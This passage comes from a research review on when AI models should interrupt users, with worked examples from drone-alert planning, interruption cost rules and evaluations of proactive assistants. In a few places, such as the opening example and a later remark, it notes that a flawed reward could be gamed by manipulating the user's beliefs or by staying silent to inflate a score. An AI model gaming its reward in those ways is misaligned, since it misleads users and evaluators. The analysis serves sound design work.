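Suppose, for example, that drone 3's battery is at 16% and will soon reach 12%, a value to which Karl already gives a probability of 0.3. If the assistant waits and then tells him about the 12%, it scores 0.7. If it first tells him about the 16%, his probability for 12% drops to 0, and the assistant scores 1 for the later message. Karl ends up with the same knowledge either way, but the assistant scores higher when it first lowers his probability for the value it later reports.

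The other reward gave some weight to non-critical properties. When this weight was small, beeps scored well because they spread a little attention over everything. A larger weight worked better, but gave results similar to those of the simpler reward.

### What the equations assume

Das and colleagues describe the belief update as an approximation. It combines hearing the message, interpreting it, finding the reading and taking it in, all in one number. But the message "Wind speed" doesn't include the reading, so Ruth has to look at the display, and she may look without noticing the reading.

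Suppose she takes in only 80% of the readings a short message points her to, while a full message tells her about the problem directly. Her attention to drone 2 is then effectively 0.72, and her belief after "Wind speed" is 0.92 instead of 0.97. Karl's belief is 0.46 instead of 0.55. d-RSA leaves out these missed readings, which makes short messages look somewhat better than they are.

The update also depends on how finely the designer divides each reading. If the user model lists every percentage point, Karl can learn that the battery is at 12% and earn no reward one step later, when it has fallen to 11%. If the model distinguishes only "critical" from "not critical", his belief stays correct. Broad divisions seem more sensible for alerts, because an operator usually needs to know that a battery is failing rather than its exact charge.

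Beliefs in d-RSA can become outdated in this way, but they never fade. Das and colleagues considered adding forgetting by multiplying each belief's *log-odds*, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*, by a fixed number *δ* at each step. With *δ* = 0.9 and no further messages, Ruth's 0.97 would fall to 0.84 in seven steps. Das and colleagues rejected this version because it needs several extra numbers that are hard to estimate.

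Das and colleagues' study with human operators suggests that forgetting matters. Participants who used the planner caught more problems than those who used a fixed-rule assistant, but their beliefs after each scene were no more accurate overall. One participant said each alert "was forgotten as the next came up". The results don't show whether participants forgot what they had learned, never formed a complete picture or had trouble recalling it. Any of these may be harmless if the operator only has to click in time, but they are more serious if the assistant assumes Ruth still knows about drone 2 when it chooses a later short message.

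The attention equation is also a simplification. In the version Das and colleagues chose, the shares of attention add up to one, so any attention that goes to drone 3 is taken from drone 2. They rejected a winner-take-all version, in which the most likely interpretation gets all the attention, after finding that it left out everything else an ambiguous message might convey, which made the assistant too cautious in choosing messages.

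People may be less limited than this. When a short alert could refer to two critical readings, the human operators clicked on both 70% of the time. They had until the end of the scene to find the other reading, so the result doesn't show that they attended to both at once. It does suggest that a vague alert can start a useful search. d-RSA represents such a search only through later messages and the small amount of attention during silence.

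Psycholinguists make a similar assumption when they use eye tracking to study how people understand speech. *Seeing is believing* tests whether the share of looks that go to an object matches how strongly the listener believes the speaker means it. The evidence is mixed, and the match is weaker when the wording is surprising, as a bare "Wind speed" may well be to an operator who is used to complete alerts.

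Finally, a designer has to write the lexicon by hand, and apparently harmless choices can change the predictions. Suppose the designer adds a fourth message, "Gusts at drone 3", which fits only the wind at drone 3. The literal speaker now uses "Wind speed" for drone 3 with probability 1/4 instead of 1/3. The predicted chance that Karl takes "Wind speed" to mean drone 2 rises from 0.50 to 0.57, although he may never have heard the new message.

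Messages can also fit a property to some degree. "Low" can describe both a battery charge and an altitude, but operators might use it more naturally for one than the other. Scontras and colleagues note that RSA works equally well when fit is a value between 0 and 1, so a designer could estimate these values from how operators talk. Das and colleagues suggest combining RSA with neural language models to reduce the manual work.

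### Updating after each word

In the published equations, a message takes full effect in the step when it begins, which favours long messages. For example, the model treats Karl as knowing about the wind at drone 2 as soon as the assistant starts to say "Drone 2 wind speed is high", two steps before the message ends.

The human operators responded before an alert had ended in roughly three cases out of ten. These early clicks came about 2.4 seconds after the start of a full alert, which lasted 2.8 seconds on average, and 1.1 seconds after the start of a short one. Even when they responded early, operators apparently needed to hear most of a full alert.

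Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018), in *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics*, apply RSA after every word instead. They give an unfinished message a meaning by asking what fraction of its possible endings would make it true of each object. The listener then reasons about why the speaker chose that word next:

L(object | words so far, next word) ∝ S(next word | words so far, object)

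In their example, a listener sees a tall cup, a short cup, a tall pitcher and a key. After the word "tall", the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the tall cup and 0.4 to the pitcher, because a speaker who meant the only pitcher would not have needed to say "tall". If the next word is "pitcher", the cup's probability falls to zero, which means the message briefly pointed the listener towards the wrong object.

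In this model, word order can affect how often a speaker adds an unnecessary colour word. Suppose there is one dress, which is red, and one hat, which is blue. A speaker who plans whole messages and is penalised for each word says "dress" with probability 0.73 and "red dress" with probability 0.27. A speaker who plans word by word says each phrase half the time, since "red" is as informative as "dress" but can't stand alone. In Spanish, where the colour comes after the noun, the word-by-word speaker also says the noun alone with probability 0.73. This fits earlier findings that English speakers add unnecessary colour words more often than Spanish speakers do.

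A drone assistant could use this by saying "Wind speed, drone 2". Ruth could start to act after the first two words, while Karl waited for the drone number. d-RSA can't represent this advantage because it treats each message as a single unit. But Das and colleagues point out that the word-by-word model looks only one step ahead, so it can't compare the benefit of finishing a message with the harm of delaying the next.

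### Updating after each turn

A listener in d-RSA can misread a message without acquiring a false belief. If Karl takes "Wind speed" to mean drone 3, then in the model he looks at drone 3 and sees that the air is calm, so his belief in danger there falls from 0.10 to 0.05. A real operator under pressure might not check. If Karl checks 80% of the time and otherwise believes what he thinks he heard, his average belief in danger at drone 3 rises to 0.15, and he might divert a drone that was safe.

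Anderson's model of conversation in *Tell Me Everything You Know* does allow for this. Two people take turns describing someone, and the model tracks both their private beliefs and their *common ground*, the information they treat as shared. After each turn, the listener's beliefs move part of the way towards the listener's own interpretation, whether or not it is correct. A *learning rate*, set to 0.2 in most of the examples, controls how far they move. Anderson uses it partly to limit the damage from any one misinterpretation.

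The learning rate can also differ between people, so a sceptical listener's beliefs can change less and an uncertain listener's more. d-RSA has no equivalent of scepticism, because an operator who attends to a reading always accepts it. That is reasonable when the display is reliable and the operator looks at it, but Anderson's rule seems the better starting point when the assistant describes something the operator can't check. In Anderson's model, silence is an empty message that leaves all beliefs unchanged, whereas in d-RSA the operator can still notice things on their own when the assistant is silent.

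Both people can contribute information in Anderson's model, and *Collaborative Rational Speech Act* (Estienne, Ben Zenou and colleagues, 2025) develops this further. In one of its tests, two players see the same row of cards, but one sees only the letters and the other only the numbers. Together they have to find the card marked A1. Each player estimates what the other can see by calculating how likely the other's past messages would be for every possible row of cards. The method could help the drone assistant learn from replies such as "Which drone?", which the published planner ignores.

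However, Estienne and colleagues assume that the facts and the initial probabilities stay fixed throughout the conversation. In d-RSA the facts change at every step, but only the assistant speaks. An assistant that held a two-way conversation with Ruth while the wind was changing would need to combine both approaches. That would take more computation, because the work at each turn grows with the number of things one side might privately know multiplied by the number the other might.

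## Deciding whether one message is worth the interruption

Even if the assistant can predict perfectly what Ruth will believe after a message, it still has to decide whether the message is worth sending. The d-RSA planner accounts for the time a message takes but applies no penalty for breaking Ruth's concentration. Other methods assign a penalty to the interruption and have the assistant speak only if the message's value exceeds it. They differ in where the penalty comes from and how they measure the message's value.

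### Speaking now or letting the user find out later

In their 1999 work on email alerts, Horvitz and colleagues weighed the disruption of an alert against what the user would lose by reading the message later. The disruption depends on what the user is doing, which the assistant has to estimate from clues such as room sound and computer activity. The rule therefore averages over the possible states of attention:

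expected cost of alerting = Σ cost(alert, state) × p(state | clues)

For the cost of delay, the system sorts messages into classes of urgency, each of which loses value at its own constant rate. Since the system can't be certain which class a message belongs to, it averages again. The result is the message's *criticality*, its expected loss per minute:

criticality = Σ loss per minute(class) × p(class | message)

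expected cost of delayed review = minutes of delay × criticality

People check their messages eventually without any prompting, so an alert saves only the delay that remains until then:

value of alerting = expected minutes until the user would look anyway × criticality

net value = value of alerting − expected cost of alerting

The assistant should speak when the net value is positive.

Suppose that during a quiet patrol the ground crew sends Ruth a written message about drone 4, and she would look at her messages in 10 minutes anyway. With probability 0.2 the message is urgent and each minute of delay costs 1.00. Otherwise each minute costs 0.01. An interruption costs 3.00 if Ruth is focused on something and 0.50 if she isn't. (The numbers are invented, and the unit could be anything that suits all the costs.)

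- **Criticality:** 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208 per minute
- **Value of alerting now:** 10 × 0.208 = 2.08
- **Cost if she is focused with probability 0.7:** 0.7 × 3.00 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 2.25, so the net value is −0.17 and the assistant waits
- **Cost if she is focused with probability 0.5:** 0.5 × 3.00 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 1.75, so the net value is 0.33 and the assistant speaks

The decision changes when the probability that she is focused passes about 0.63. It also depends heavily on the estimated probability of urgency, because the urgent case accounts for 2.00 of the alert's value of 2.08. If that probability were 0.15 instead of 0.2, the alert would be worth about 1.59, and the assistant would stay silent in both cases.

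The formula assumes that an unread message contains news. In the drone console example, Ruth may already know what the alert says. If the user model assigns that a probability of 0.4, the alert is worth 0.6 × 2.08 ≈ 1.25, which is less than the cost of interrupting her in either case.

Even when speaking now has a positive net value, waiting may have a higher one. Suppose Ruth is focused with probability 0.5, but the assistant can hear her finishing a radio call and expects her to be free in a minute. An alert then would still save nine minutes of delay. After subtracting only 0.50 for the interruption, its net value would be 9 × 0.208 − 0.50 ≈ 1.37, compared with 0.33 for speaking immediately. Horvitz and colleagues allow for this by letting the designer measure the delay until the user becomes free, instead of until the user looks unprompted. Measured that way, an immediate alert saves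 one minute, worth 0.21, which is less than the 1.75 subtracted for interrupting her now.

Assuming a constant rate of loss works better for email than for failing drones. If drone 4 has to turn back within five minutes, a four-minute delay may do no harm, while a six-minute delay may mean losing the drone. The assistant must therefore estimate how likely Ruth is to look before the deadline, as well as the average delay, which would be enough if the rate were constant. Horvitz and colleagues note that losses can be nonlinear in this way, and give the example of a message about a meeting, whose value falls more slowly once the meeting is over.

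The same rule applies when the assistant combines several messages into one alert. It adds up their separate values and subtracts the penalty for one longer interruption. A message worth 1.00 does not justify an interruption with a penalty of 2.25, but three such messages together justify a longer one with a penalty of 2.60, because their values add up to 3.00. The sum is too high when the messages overlap, as they would if one storm caused wind warnings for two drones.

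Deciding whether to interrupt requires a usable estimate of how critical a message is. Horvitz and colleagues trained a text classifier on about 1,500 emails that someone had sorted into high and low priority. It used features such as whether the email was sent to the user alone, whether it mentioned a deadline and whether it used the past or future tense. One of the researchers then rated the criticality of 200 incoming emails from 1 to 100, and the ratings correlated with the system's estimates at 0.9, a good result for one person's inbox. The paper includes no test of whether people worked better with the alerts that the full rule would send, and someone still had to judge how disruptive an interruption would be.

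### Using a change of plan as the measure of benefit

GOMA, the household assistant built by Ying and colleagues, needs fewer such judgements. It predicts what its partner will do with and without a particular fact and speaks if the two predictions differ enough:

reward for sharing a fact = D(plan with the fact ‖ plan without it) − C

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Buschmeier and Kopp used to decide when to ask for feedback. Here it compares the probabilities of the partner's possible next actions. *C* is a fixed penalty for communicating. Silence has a reward of 0, and the robot chooses the option with the highest reward. It can also ask for a fact if the answer would change its own plan by more than *C*.

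Suppose *C* is 0.5 and the operator can either check drone 3 or carry on. Karl would check it with probability 0.1, or 0.9 if he knew about the battery. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76, which is above *C*, so the assistant tells him. Ruth already suspects a problem and would check with probability 0.8. The same news would raise this to 0.9, a divergence of only 0.04, so the assistant says nothing.

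However, a large change in a plan can bring little benefit. Suppose Karl is about to land drone 4 at pad A because he thinks pad B is occupied. Pad B is actually free, and it is slightly closer, so using it would save one second. If telling him this raises the probability that he chooses pad B from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is again 1.76, and the rule gives this message the same score as one that saves a drone.

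Staying silent when a message is needed is the more dangerous error. Suppose a check would prevent a crash with a loss of 100. A message that raises the probability that Ruth checks from 0.8 to 0.9 is then worth 10, but GOMA's rule scores it at 0.04, so the assistant stays silent. Ying and colleagues say they use their reward as a proxy because it is hard to estimate how a remark will affect performance on the whole task.

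A better measure for high-stakes work existed long before GOMA. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, a paper first published in 1995, value information by how much it improves the user's decision:

value of information = utility of the action chosen with it − utility of the action chosen without it

The system evaluates both actions using all the data it has, including data the user hasn't seen. The value is zero if the new information wouldn't change the action. Otherwise, the value depends on what the change achieves, so the news about pad B is worth one second. A fuller version subtracts the losses caused by the time spent reviewing the extra data. It also averages over the actions users are likely to take, since they don't always choose the best one.

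Horvitz and Barry developed these measures for flight engineers at NASA who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. The better measure requires a utility for each combination of fault, action and delay, plus a model of what each kind of user would do. To model trainees, the researchers asked expert trainers to start with the best available model of an engine and remove the distinctions that trainees tend to miss. This much modelling makes sense for a spacecraft or a fleet of drones, but probably not for a task like finding forks.

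GOMA did well in the settings its designers had in mind. They tested it in two environments:

- **Overcooked**, a cooking game, which they changed so that the two partners worked in separate rooms and couldn't see each other's progress. Cooked food cooled down, so the partners had to finish their dishes at about the same time. The human partner was simulated.
- **VirtualHome**, a household simulator, in which the partners collected objects for tasks such as setting a table. The researchers ran it with a simulated partner and then with 12 people.

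In Overcooked, a team with GOMA finished in 46.8 steps on average, a 45% speedup over one cook working alone. The team scored 58.1 on a combined measure of steps, messages and penalties for cold food, where lower is better, compared with 65.1 for a team that never communicated. A team that announced every finished subtask and regularly asked for updates scored 72.0, worse than the team that never communicated.

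In the VirtualHome simulations, the speedup was 56%. GOMA beat both an assistant that shared random facts the partner didn't know and a language-model agent that reported only on its own part of the task. The 12 people also finished faster with GOMA than with the other assistants and gave it better ratings. Each person completed only one trial with each assistant, so the human result is encouraging but imprecise. The experiments show that choosing facts by relevance to the partner's plan beats choosing them at random. They don't compare GOMA with a rule that values information by its effect on the outcome, which is the comparison that would matter for drones.

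Random facts helped the simulated partner slightly because some happened to be useful, but they didn't help the human partners, who stopped paying attention after hearing too many irrelevant ones.

### When unneeded advice makes people stop listening

A fixed penalty per message can't represent that loss of attention, because the loss affects later messages. In *When not to help*, Mark Steyvers and Lukas Mayer built a model in which this loss is the only drawback of speaking, so the designer doesn't have to set a separate penalty for interruptions.

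In their simulation, a user makes a series of decisions in familiar or unfamiliar situations. Without help, the user is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. If the AI offers advice, the user follows it with probability *θ*, which represents engagement, and anyone who follows the advice decides correctly. Engagement then changes at a rate *η*, set to 0.3:

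| What happened | New engagement |
|---|---|
| Advice, but the user would have been right anyway | *θ*(1 − *η*) |
| The user followed advice that prevented a mistake | *θ* + (1 − *θ*)*η* |
| The user ignored advice and made a mistake | *θ* + (1 − *θ*)*η* |
| No advice, and the user was right | *θ* |
| No advice, and the user made a mistake | *θ* + (1 − *θ*)*η* |

When a fully engaged user receives three pieces of unneeded advice, their engagement drops from 1 to 0.70, then 0.49, then 0.34. After 20 pieces, it is below 0.001. If the situation then becomes unfamiliar, the user will almost certainly ignore the first warning that matters.

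The AI can tell which situations are familiar but can't observe engagement directly, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The AI divides engagement into 20 levels and keeps a probability for each. Before every decision, it simulates the consequences of advising and of staying silent over the next several steps, then chooses the option that should lead to more correct decisions. Because the reward counts only correct decisions, silence is worthwhile only when it keeps the user listening.

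In an illustration with 100 decisions, the situation switched between familiar and unfamiliar every 20 steps. The user decided correctly 91% of the time with the planned advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none.

The method's advantage was smaller in a wider set of simulations with the same values for the user's ability and rate of change. The results there were 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1%, so planning gained three percentage points over constant advice instead of six. When the user was right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, the advantage vanished because the best policy was to advise constantly.

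An assistant that simply advised in every unfamiliar situation and no others might also do as well, without estimating engagement. It would behave much like the planner. In the illustration, the planner withheld advice in familiar situations, and in most of the other settings it advised about half the time, which matches how often the situation was unfamiliar. Steyvers and Mayer didn't include this simpler rule in their comparison.

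Two assumptions matter more for a real assistant. The first is that advice never contains errors, so the model has no rule for how engagement changes when someone follows wrong advice. A false alarm about drone 3 could reduce Karl's trust in the assistant far more than a redundant alarm would. The second is that engagement follows the model's equations. The model contains no human data, and although the alert-fatigue findings of Ancker and colleagues fit the general idea, nobody has shown that the equations hold. The rule that mistakes restore engagement is particularly doubtful, since a person who makes a mistake after ignoring an alert may never find out.

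Still, the idea fits easily into the net-value rule. In the earlier example, alerting Ruth about the ground crew's message had a net value of 0.33. Suppose her engagement is 0.8. If the message isn't urgent, which has a probability of 0.8, the alert lowers her engagement to 0.56. If the message is useful, which has a probability of 0.2, her engagement rises to 0.86. Her expected engagement after the alert is therefore 0.62, a drop of 0.18. If a later warning worth 5.00 will reach her only if she is still listening, the alert also reduces that warning's expected value by 0.18 × 5.00, or 0.90. The alert's net value falls to −0.57, so the assistant should let her find the message herself.

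### Letting a model judge the moment directly

Every rule so far needs someone to supply costs, utilities or rates of change. Another approach is to give the situation to a language model, or another trained network, and let it decide whether to speak. This is attractive when nobody could list the relevant states in advance. For example, a designer can list 24 drone readings but not everything that might help four friends plan a trip.

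Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, tested how AI models time messages in group chats. They had 89 people hold 35 typed conversations about research topics or plans for trips and events. The participants then wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, such as a note about cheaper restaurants. For each message, group members marked the ideal point to insert it and the range of acceptable points. The researchers then gave the same messages to 15 models, in 28 configurations, and asked when to send them.

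| Who chose the moment | Matched someone's ideal point | Within someone's acceptable range |
|---|---|---|
| Models, seeing the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Models, deciding live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, deciding with the next five turns visible | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| People outside the group, deciding live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random choice | 3.7% | 25.5% |

When deciding live, the models sent 46.4% of messages before anyone's acceptable range had begun and only 1.0% after every range had ended. The outsiders were also early, but less often (39.7%). The models' figures are averages over all configurations, and the models varied widely. The best one matched an ideal point 32.8% of the time, more often than the outsiders did, and the worst matched one 6.2% of the time.

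This is partly because the models rarely considered waiting. The researchers used another language model to classify the reasoning behind the decisions to speak. About 93% of the justifications argued only that the message was relevant at that point, and 0.14% explicitly weighed waiting for a better moment. The models also needed to judge whether the message would fit better later. In the radio-call example, speaking at once had a positive net value, but waiting a minute was much better.

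The live test is also hard to pass because a model's first "yes" is final. Suppose the acceptable range begins after 25 turns and a model has a 3% chance of wrongly answering "yes" at each one. It will speak too early 53% of the time, even though it is right in 97% of those individual decisions. The same arithmetic applies to any drone assistant that decides every second whether to speak.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with preferences that people formed after seeing the whole conversation, so their test can't show whether a message at the preferred moment would have improved the discussion. Participants matched another group member's preferred moment only 41% of the time, so no assistant could have satisfied everyone.

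Other evaluations come closer to measuring benefit. In *Great! The Next Step Is*, Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that guides people through physical tasks, such as making a badge with a button press. The existing system waited for the user to ask for the next instruction. Using recordings of 1,179 steps, the researchers estimated how much time a system could save by noticing when a step was complete and moving on without being asked, and counted how often it would move on too soon.

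| Method | Possible time saved | Moved on when the step wasn't correctly complete |
|---|---|---|
| Wait as long as an expert took | 35.8% | 39.6% |
| Wait 10 seconds longer than the expert | 23.6% | 18.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, watching video | 45.3% | 47.9% |
| GPT-5.4, checking an image every second | 32.3% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing when to check again | 31.9% | 11.0% |

A timer based on one expert's speed did about as well as many of the prompted models. The version of Gemini that watched video had the highest accuracy on individual judgements, but it would have interrupted wrongly on nearly half the steps. The best method depends on how much time the user loses when the assistant moves on too soon. If every step offered 10 seconds of possible savings and these percentages applied to all steps, the video version would save about 1.3 seconds more per step than letting Gemini choose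 when to check, but would move on wrongly 37 percentage points more often. The video version would be the better choice only if a premature instruction delayed the user by less than about 3.6 seconds.

Andrist and colleagues conclude that recognising a finished step isn't enough to decide when to act, and that an assistant must also weigh drawbacks, benefits and uncertainty. Their experiment was entirely offline. They also left out slower reasoning models, and newer ones may recognise finished steps more reliably.

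Training can greatly improve an assistant's decisions about when to speak. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) studied an assistant that listens to conversations and offers hints of one to three words, such as a name the user is trying to remember. It had to decide whether to speak at each of 28,058 pauses, of which 12% called for a hint. The study measured timing with the *F1 score*, which is high only if the assistant catches most of the right moments and gives few hints at the wrong ones. A trained model with about a billion parameters scored 0.80. On a smaller sample of the same pauses, a language model given only instructions scored 0.14, or 0.19 with four examples.

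Many well-timed hints were still poor. The published rates imply that the trained model and its hint generator would produce about 3,680 hints, of which roughly 2,820 would come at the right moments and 880 would match the reference hint exactly. Exact matching is a strict test, because a different hint may be just as useful. But the timing score may be too high, because the dialogues and labels are partly synthetic and the trained model learned from the same kind of labels that the researchers used to test it. The prompted model had to guess what the researchers counted as a good moment.

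Using a trained model like this also requires deciding how much harm a false alarm does. The model produces a score for each pause and speaks when the score passes a threshold. Let *B* be the benefit of a well-timed hint and *A* the harm of a false alarm. If the score is an accurate probability *p* that the user needs a hint, speaking is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, or when *p* is above *A*/(*A* + *B*). A threshold of 0.6 therefore implies that the harm of a false alarm is 1.5 times the benefit of a well-timed hint. Talukder and Haque recommend setting the threshold for each use according to how many false alarms are tolerable.

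Results from two other systems support separating the decision to speak from the choice of words. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) trained a separate timing model and left the response-writing model unchanged. This raised F1 by 11.9 points when the instructions stated what to help with and by 4.7 points when they gave only a general role. In *ProACT* (2026), GPT-5.4 first diagnosed whether a group needed help and then spoke or stayed silent. This raised the share of its behaviour judged appropriate to 89.6%, from 65.2% when it generated a reply in one pass. An assistant can improve such a score by speaking less, so evaluators need to check its silences as carefully as its messages.

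*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) combines the two approaches in SpotMe, an assistant for people exploring a public dashboard of police data. SpotMe prompts GPT-5.4 to consider the strength of the evidence, the expected benefit of helping, and the downsides of staying silent and of intervening. These are close to the quantities in the net-value rule, but the model weighs them in words. SpotMe can stay silent, help directly or ask whether the user wants help, which is useful when the evidence is weak.

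Of 16 people who tried SpotMe, 13 gave it at least 5 out of 7 for intervening at appropriate moments, but one said that it responded "quicker than I think I'm done with my thoughts". The study had no comparison system, so the ratings can't show whether listing the costs improved the timing. Users benefited most clearly from being able to inspect the reasons for a decision, including a decision to say nothing, and object to it. One participant told the system, "Don't stay silent next time", after reading an explanation.

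The smart-glasses study by Pu and colleagues comes closest to comparing the approaches directly, but it doesn't settle which is better at timing.

For the drone console, it seems sensible to have trained models estimate how likely Ruth is to be busy or to have missed a problem, and to have an explicit formula weigh those probabilities against the cost of losing a drone. The designer can then inspect the formula and correct a cost that proves wrong. The formula is also fast, whereas SpotMe typically took about 13 seconds to reach a decision, and a full spoken alert about a drone lasts less than three seconds.

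## Planning a sequence of messages over a short horizon

Even a message worth interrupting the user for can come at a bad time, because it keeps the voice channel busy. A full alert about the wind takes three steps, so the assistant can't mention the battery until the fourth. Das and colleagues' drone planner therefore chooses a whole sequence of messages at once.

### How the best message now can be the wrong one

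In the opening example, the wind at drone 2 becomes critical at step 1 and the battery of drone 3 at step 2. Ruth gives the wind fault a probability of 0.7 and the battery fault 0.1. "Wind speed" would raise the first figure to 0.97, and a full message about either fault would raise her belief in it to 1. The reward at each step is the sum of her beliefs in the faults that are critical at that step. (The examples here leave out beeps and what she notices unaided.)

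A *greedy* assistant picks whichever message gives the highest reward at the current step. At step 1 only the wind counts. The full alert scores 1.00 and "Wind speed" scores 0.97, so the greedy assistant names the drone. Over six steps, that choice compares with the shorter one as follows:

| Plan for Ruth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full wind alert, then full battery alert (greedy) | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 9.20 |
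| "Wind speed", then full battery alert | 0.97 | 1.07 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 9.92 |

The greedy plan gains 0.03 in five of the six steps but loses 0.87 in the third, when Ruth could already have known about the battery.

The greedy choice is right for Karl. The greedy plan scores 9.20 for him too, while the shorter plan scores only 7.40 because "Wind speed" leaves him at 0.55.

Greedy assistants lean towards full alerts because of the belief update. A message raises the reward by the sum, over all critical readings, of the attention it sends to each reading multiplied by what the user still has to learn about it. Since the shares of attention add up to at most one, no message can raise the reward more in its first step than a full alert about the critical reading the user knows least about. A greedy assistant therefore has no reason to choose a shorter message unless too few steps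 remain for a full alert.

### The planner's objective

The full planner scores complete sequences. Write *H* for the horizon, the number of steps it plans over, and *u*₁ to *u*ₕ for what it does at each step:

total reward = reward at step 1 + reward at step 2 + … + reward at step *H*

It picks the sequence with the highest total, but if a message that takes *k* steps starts at step *t*, no other message can start before step *t* + *k*. Das and colleagues mark the remaining steps of each message with an X, so one five-step plan is written: full battery alert, X, X, "Wind speed", X.

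The user's beliefs stay the same during the busy steps, but those steps still earn reward, as one of the published plans shows. The plan covers three faults, all critical from step 1, with two full alerts and one silent step, and it scores 13.47. If only those three steps earned reward, the total could not exceed 9.

A long message lowers the total reward only if it delays something useful, so extra detail does no harm when nothing else needs saying. The planner weights all steps equally, but what the user learns early still adds more to the total because it is rewarded at every later step.

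### A five-step example

Now suppose that both faults are critical from step 1 and the planner has five steps, enough for one full alert and one short one. Ruth still starts at 0.7 for the wind and 0.1 for the battery. Saying only "Battery" would raise the battery figure to 0.55, because she would be equally likely to think of another drone. In the model, beliefs change when a message starts and then stay the same.

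| Plan for Ruth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full battery alert, then "Wind speed" | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 9.04 |
| "Wind speed", then full battery alert | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 8.05 |
| Full wind alert, then "Battery" | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.55 | 6.40 |

The first two plans leave Ruth with the same beliefs, but she learns about the battery two steps sooner under the first. The third plan uses the detailed message for the fault she already expected, so she still has to guess about the other.

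Karl gives each fault a probability of 0.1 and has an even chance of reading either short message. For him, the first and third plans tie at 6.40, and the second scores 5.95. A planner that treats every user like Karl can't choose between the first and third plans. If it tossed a coin, Ruth would get 7.72 on average, less than she would get from the second plan. Looking ahead therefore helps little here unless the planner also knows which user it is addressing.

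The ranking for Ruth doesn't depend on the assumption that beliefs change as soon as a message starts. If they changed only in a message's last step, the three plans would score 6.97, 5.98 and 5.35.

The length of the horizon affects the wording. With a sixth step, the best plan would be two full alerts, which would score 11.10, compared with 11.01 for ending with the short message "Wind speed". The five-step planner uses the short message partly because its calculation stops at step 5, although the real scene continues. An assistant that works all day should therefore replan as it goes, so that it doesn't shorten messages to fit an arbitrary end point.

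### What 800 simulated scenes showed

Das and colleagues tested the planner in 800 simulated scenes of seven steps each. The first fault appeared between steps 1 and 3, and faults were zero to three steps apart. The simulated users started with a 10%, 25%, 50% or 80% chance of being right about each fault, and their beliefs about the other readings were either fairly accurate or vague and often wrong.

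Four versions of the planner handled every scene:

| Version | Uses this user's beliefs | Plans ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Basic d-RSA | No | No |
| d-RSA with priors | Yes | No |
| d-RSA with planning | No | Yes |
| Full d-RSA | Yes | Yes |

The full version and the priors-only version differ only in planning, so comparing them isolates its effect. Comparing the full version with the planning-only version isolates the effect of knowing the user.

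The full version earned more reward than each of the others (p < 0.01). This was almost guaranteed, because the full planner searched every allowed sequence and scored each one with an accurate model of the simulated user, so no other version could find a better plan by the same measure. The conditions that produced large differences are more informative. Planning helped more when the planner also had the user's beliefs (p = 0.02), as in the five-step example. The full version's advantage was greatest when scenes had many faults or the faults came close together. Knowing the user helped most when users started out well informed, because only then could the planner safely shorten its messages.

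The two greedy versions mostly sent full alerts, as expected from the argument above. The full version had the lowest ratio of full alerts to vaguer ones, and it was the only version in which that ratio fell as users' awareness rose. Planning also made messages vaguer when faults clustered in time, because saving a step is more valuable when another fault still needs attention.

For faults that the user didn't expect, the researchers measured the delay from the start of the fault to the first message that should move the user's beliefs towards the truth. Faults that the planner never mentioned counted as a delay of seven steps. The full version had the shortest delays, followed by the priors-only version.

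Only the full version clearly delayed reporting expected faults so that it could report unexpected ones sooner (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.13, where zero means no preference). The interval for the priors-only version was −0.04 to 0.06, but the two versions didn't differ significantly (p = 0.12). The evidence that this behaviour needs planning, and not just knowledge of the user, is therefore weak.

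In crowded scenes, the full version sometimes gave an early warning by mentioning a reading before it became critical, as in the first row below. The last column shows what the total would have been if the user had known about every fault as soon as it became critical.

| Scene | Basic d-RSA | Full d-RSA | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four faults, all from step 3 | Two silent steps, "Drone 1 wind speed", "Distance": 5.29 | "Drone 4 altitude", "Drone 3 no-fly zone", beep: 11.24 | 20 |
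| Three faults, all from step 1 | "Drone 1 battery", "Drone 1 wind speed", beep: 8.98 | "Drone 3 altitude", "Drone 1 battery", silence: 13.47 | 21 |
| Four faults, from steps 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Silence, "Drone 2 distance", "Drone 3 altitude": 9.65 | Silence, beep, "Altitude", "Drone 3 distance": 12.29 | 18 |

In the first scene, the basic version waits for two steps because nothing is critical yet, and then four faults arrive at once. The full version uses those steps to talk about drone 4's altitude. When the channel is free again at step 4, the user has already heard about one of the four faults. An early alert can also make the user expect trouble with a particular reading, so a beep is enough later.

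The planner could exploit the rejected reward by sending alerts early. The final reward measures only how accurate the user's beliefs are once a reading is critical, so an early alert increases the reward only if it leaves the user better informed at that point.

In the second scene, both versions send two full alerts, and the full version gains only by putting a different fault first. In the third, it gains by fitting three messages into the time that the basic version spends on two, but it still has no room to name the last fault, a no-fly zone near drone 4. Das and colleagues chose these scenes to illustrate the full version's advantage, so the scenes don't show how large that advantage typically is.

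### What the planner knew in advance

Unlike a real assistant, the planner in these scenes had access to every future reading and to the user's initial beliefs.

Some of the planner's most impressive behaviour depends on access to the actual future. It can warn about a critical altitude two steps early because it plans with the altitude's true future values. A real assistant would have only a forecast, so some of its early warnings would be false alarms.

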